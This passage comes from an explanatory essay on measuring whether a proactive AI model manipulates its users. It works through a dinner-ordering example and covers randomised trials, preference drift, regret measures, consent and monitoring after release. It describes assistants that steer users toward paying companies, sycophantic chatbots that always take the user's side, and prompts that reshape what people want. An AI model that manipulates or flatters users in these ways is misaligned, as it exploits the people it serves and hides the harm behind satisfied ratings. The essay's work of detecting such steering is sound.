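Most of the 73 will be trivial, and some will be improvements. With a million users, there would be 73 million a year, and they would matter more if they all leaned the same way, for example towards companies that pay the provider.

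She could never detect this herself. Even if she silenced a random half of her prompts for a year, chance would typically produce a difference of about 1.2 points, which is larger than the effect. A provider could easily detect it with about 78,000 prompts, half of them withheld, which 100 people generate in 40 days. So a provider can know that its assistant is steering people even though none of them can find out.

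### Predictions that come true because of the assistant

A further problem is that the assistant's suggestions strengthen the habits it predicts. If it suggests ordering dinner because the woman often does, she will order more often, and its next prediction will be more accurate, partly because of its own prompts.

A simple model shows how this could work. Let hₜ be the chance that she orders on late evening t if the assistant says nothing. A prompt raises that evening's chance by e. Afterwards, her habit moves a small fraction a of the way towards what she did, where ordering counts as 1 and not ordering as 0. The average effect of a prompted evening on her habit is then

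hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + a[(hₜ + e) − hₜ] = hₜ + ae

On an evening without a prompt, e is zero and her habit stays the same on average.

Suppose she starts at 50 per cent, a prompt adds 5 points, and a is 0.02. Each prompt strengthens the habit by a tenth of a point. After 100 prompted evenings, she orders 60 per cent of the time without a prompt and 65 per cent with one. An assistant that kept updating its estimate would have looked accurate throughout, and its developers could cite that accuracy as proof that it understands her.

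A micro-randomised trial would miss most of this. If the assistant prompts her on a random half of the 100 evenings, her habit rises from 50 to 55 per cent. But the stronger habit also raises her orders on evenings without a prompt, so the gap between prompted and unprompted evenings stays at 5 points. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing such designs, explains that micro-randomised trials answer questions about short-term effects.

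To see the drift, the tester needs a separate group who get no prompts. In this model, that group stays at 50 per cent. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention*, a protocol for testing an app for people with chronic pain, combines the two methods. Its first trial compares the app with and without prompts for four weeks, and a later trial randomises individual prompts for twelve weeks.

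It also helps to switch the assistant off for a fortnight at the end. If people who had prompts for six months still order more than the comparison group, the prompts have changed their habits. If the difference disappears, each prompt affected only the evening it was sent. The loop may be weaker than in this example, since people can tire of prompts, as HeartSteps users apparently did.

### Learning or steering

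A changed habit isn't necessarily bad. The woman may have discovered that she likes having her evenings free. But the assistant may also have changed what she wants, in which case her present wishes are a poor standard for judging the assistant.

Researchers usually model this effect by letting a person's preferences depend partly on what the system has done to her. Suppose that in January she would rate an evening of cooking 6 out of 10 and a takeaway 5. By July, after six months of prompts, she rates cooking 4 and a takeaway 6. A takeaway is therefore one point worse than cooking by her January preferences but two points better by her July preferences. A system trained to maximise her future ratings would count the change as a success, even if the prompts had only put her off cooking. *Tailored to you* reviews earlier research on recommender systems, which raised the same concern that personalised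 systems may shape people's preferences instead of adapting to them.

Neither set of preferences is automatically the right one to judge by. If we used January's, we would have to reject even changes that came from her learning something, while if we used July's, we would approve any change that lasts. An experiment can help by showing what caused the change.

In one design, the assistant prompts one randomly chosen group towards takeaways and another towards cooking, and leaves a third alone. If people are mainly learning what suits them, the first two groups should have similar preferences once they have tried both options. If they are mainly being steered, each of those groups will prefer the option the assistant promoted to it. For a fair comparison, the tester should give everyone two weeks of each option at the end, because someone who has hardly cooked for six months has had little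 chance to learn whether she enjoys it.

Suppose that after this fortnight 62 per cent of the takeaway group prefer takeaways on late evenings, compared with 48 per cent of the cooking group and 54 per cent of the group that got no prompts. The direction of the prompts then accounts for the 14-point gap between the takeaway and cooking groups. If all three groups had moved from 50 to about 60 per cent, the direction of the prompts would explain little, and something all three groups shared, such as the fortnight itself, would be the more likely cause.

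A fourth group could receive just the facts, such as what dinner costs each month and how long cooking takes, without any recommendation. If their preferences shift as much as those of the people who got prompts, information probably accounts for most of the prompts' effect.

### What satisfaction, acceptance and regret miss

Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure and probably the least useful for detecting manipulation. In Sabour and colleagues' trial, between 76 and 87 per cent of participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. People who discussed their problems with a chatbot that always took their side felt better after talking to it than people who used a neutral one. But they ended up slightly less satisfied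 with their social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. In a separate experiment, people tried these two chatbots and a third that challenged them, and most preferred the one that took their side.

A single rating can leave out part of even what users think. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day study of a coding assistant that makes unprompted suggestions, 87 per cent of participants found the feature easy to use, but only 27 per cent rated its chat suggestions as reliable.

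A high acceptance rate can come from good offers or, as in version D, from bad timing. A low rate is ambiguous too. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), which uses simulated users, distinguishes rejecting a proposal from putting it aside to find out more. Putting it aside may only mean that the assistant spoke too early.

Reversals, such as cancelled orders and returned goods, are better evidence because they take effort. But they undercount mistakes, because some people don't make that effort and some purchases, such as a meal already eaten, can't be returned.

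Regret comes closest to measuring what matters, but it also misses some cases. People tend to justify what they have already done. They can't regret missing an option they never heard about, or resent a payment they don't know exists. If the assistant has changed what someone wants, she will judge the result by her new preferences and find nothing to regret.

The average rate of regret can also hide the harm. Suppose that on 100 silent evenings people order 50 dinners and regret 5 of them, and on 100 prompted evenings they order 60 and regret 9. The overall regret rate rises only from 10 to 15 per cent, but the prompts led to ten extra dinners and four extra regrets. People therefore regretted about 40 per cent of the dinners that the assistant caused, assuming the prompts didn't change how they felt about dinners they would have ordered anyway. The tester should also ask about evenings when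 people didn't order, because some people will wish they had.

It helps to ask people twice whether they regret accepting an offer, once the next morning and again after telling them how the assistant chose it. If regret is much higher the second time, they had lacked information that mattered to them.

None of these measures is good enough to train an assistant on, so they don't fill the gap that An identified. HeartSteps could use step counts, but there is no equivalent measure of whether someone had a good evening.

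### Consent and privacy

Researchers most want to measure harmful manipulation, but they can't ethically subject people to it. Akbulut and colleagues used invented products, small sums and a compulsory debriefing with a quiz. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition. These precautions were right, but because of them the studies leave out real losses and the people who are easiest to exploit.

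A provider with a live product can run a safer trial by removing the suspected manipulation instead of adding it. If it thinks that late-evening offers take advantage of tired people, it can stop those offers for a random half of its users and see what changes. At worst, those users miss a suggestion. The trial should exclude medicine reminders and danger warnings, because withholding them could do harm.

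People should agree to take part, and the provider can tell them that the assistant will sometimes stay silent at random, but not when. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students similarly knew that only some of them would get AI feedback. But *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that people behave differently when they know someone is logging what they do. Because this affects all the groups, it distorts the comparison between them less than it distorts the overall figures.

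The trial could easily become more intrusive than the assistant. To learn whether the woman cooked, a tester might want her shopping records, her location and footage from her kitchen camera. The tester mostly needs three facts for each evening: whether the assistant was about to speak, how the coin landed, and whether the woman then placed an order. The tester can ask her about the rest. Friends whose messages the assistant reads haven't consented to anything, so their words should stay out of the trial's records. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues debriefed the participants in their five-day trial and then let them have their data permanently deleted. A provider should offer the same.

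### Watching the assistant after release

Some of the measurement has to continue after release, because a trial before release tests one version of the assistant on new users. The provider will later update the model, sign contracts with restaurants and add new sensors, while users gradually stop checking what the assistant suggests.

The provider could ask for volunteers and randomly assign a small share of them to an assistant that answers requests but makes no unprompted offers. With a million volunteers, 1 per cent gives a comparison group of 10,000. The same people should stay in the group for at least six months, because gradual effects can't be detected if its members change every week. For the other volunteers, the assistant can withhold one unprompted offer in twenty at random, so that the provider can continually estimate the effect of each kind of offer.

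*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) advises researchers to measure three things separately: what the system does, how people use it, and what happens to them. For a dinner assistant, these might be the number of offers it makes after 9 p.m., the share of offers people accept, and how much people spend and whether they regret it. An increase in late offers is a reason to check the other two measures, but it doesn't show that anyone is worse off.

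The paper also warns against reading too much into heavy use. In a four-week trial of chatbots, the conditions researchers assigned had no significant effect on the outcomes they measured, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. One reason may be that lonely people talk to chatbots more. A provider that looked only at its heaviest users could wrongly blame its assistant, or wrongly excuse it by assuming those users were already unhappy. The randomly chosen comparison group avoids both mistakes.

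The provider should decide in advance what result would make it act. It might promise to suspend a type of prompt if users regret more than a quarter of the purchases it causes, or if people who receive the prompts spend 5 per cent more on takeaways than the comparison group without being any happier with their evenings. Without such a limit, a team whose prompts raise spending may well report the increase as growth.
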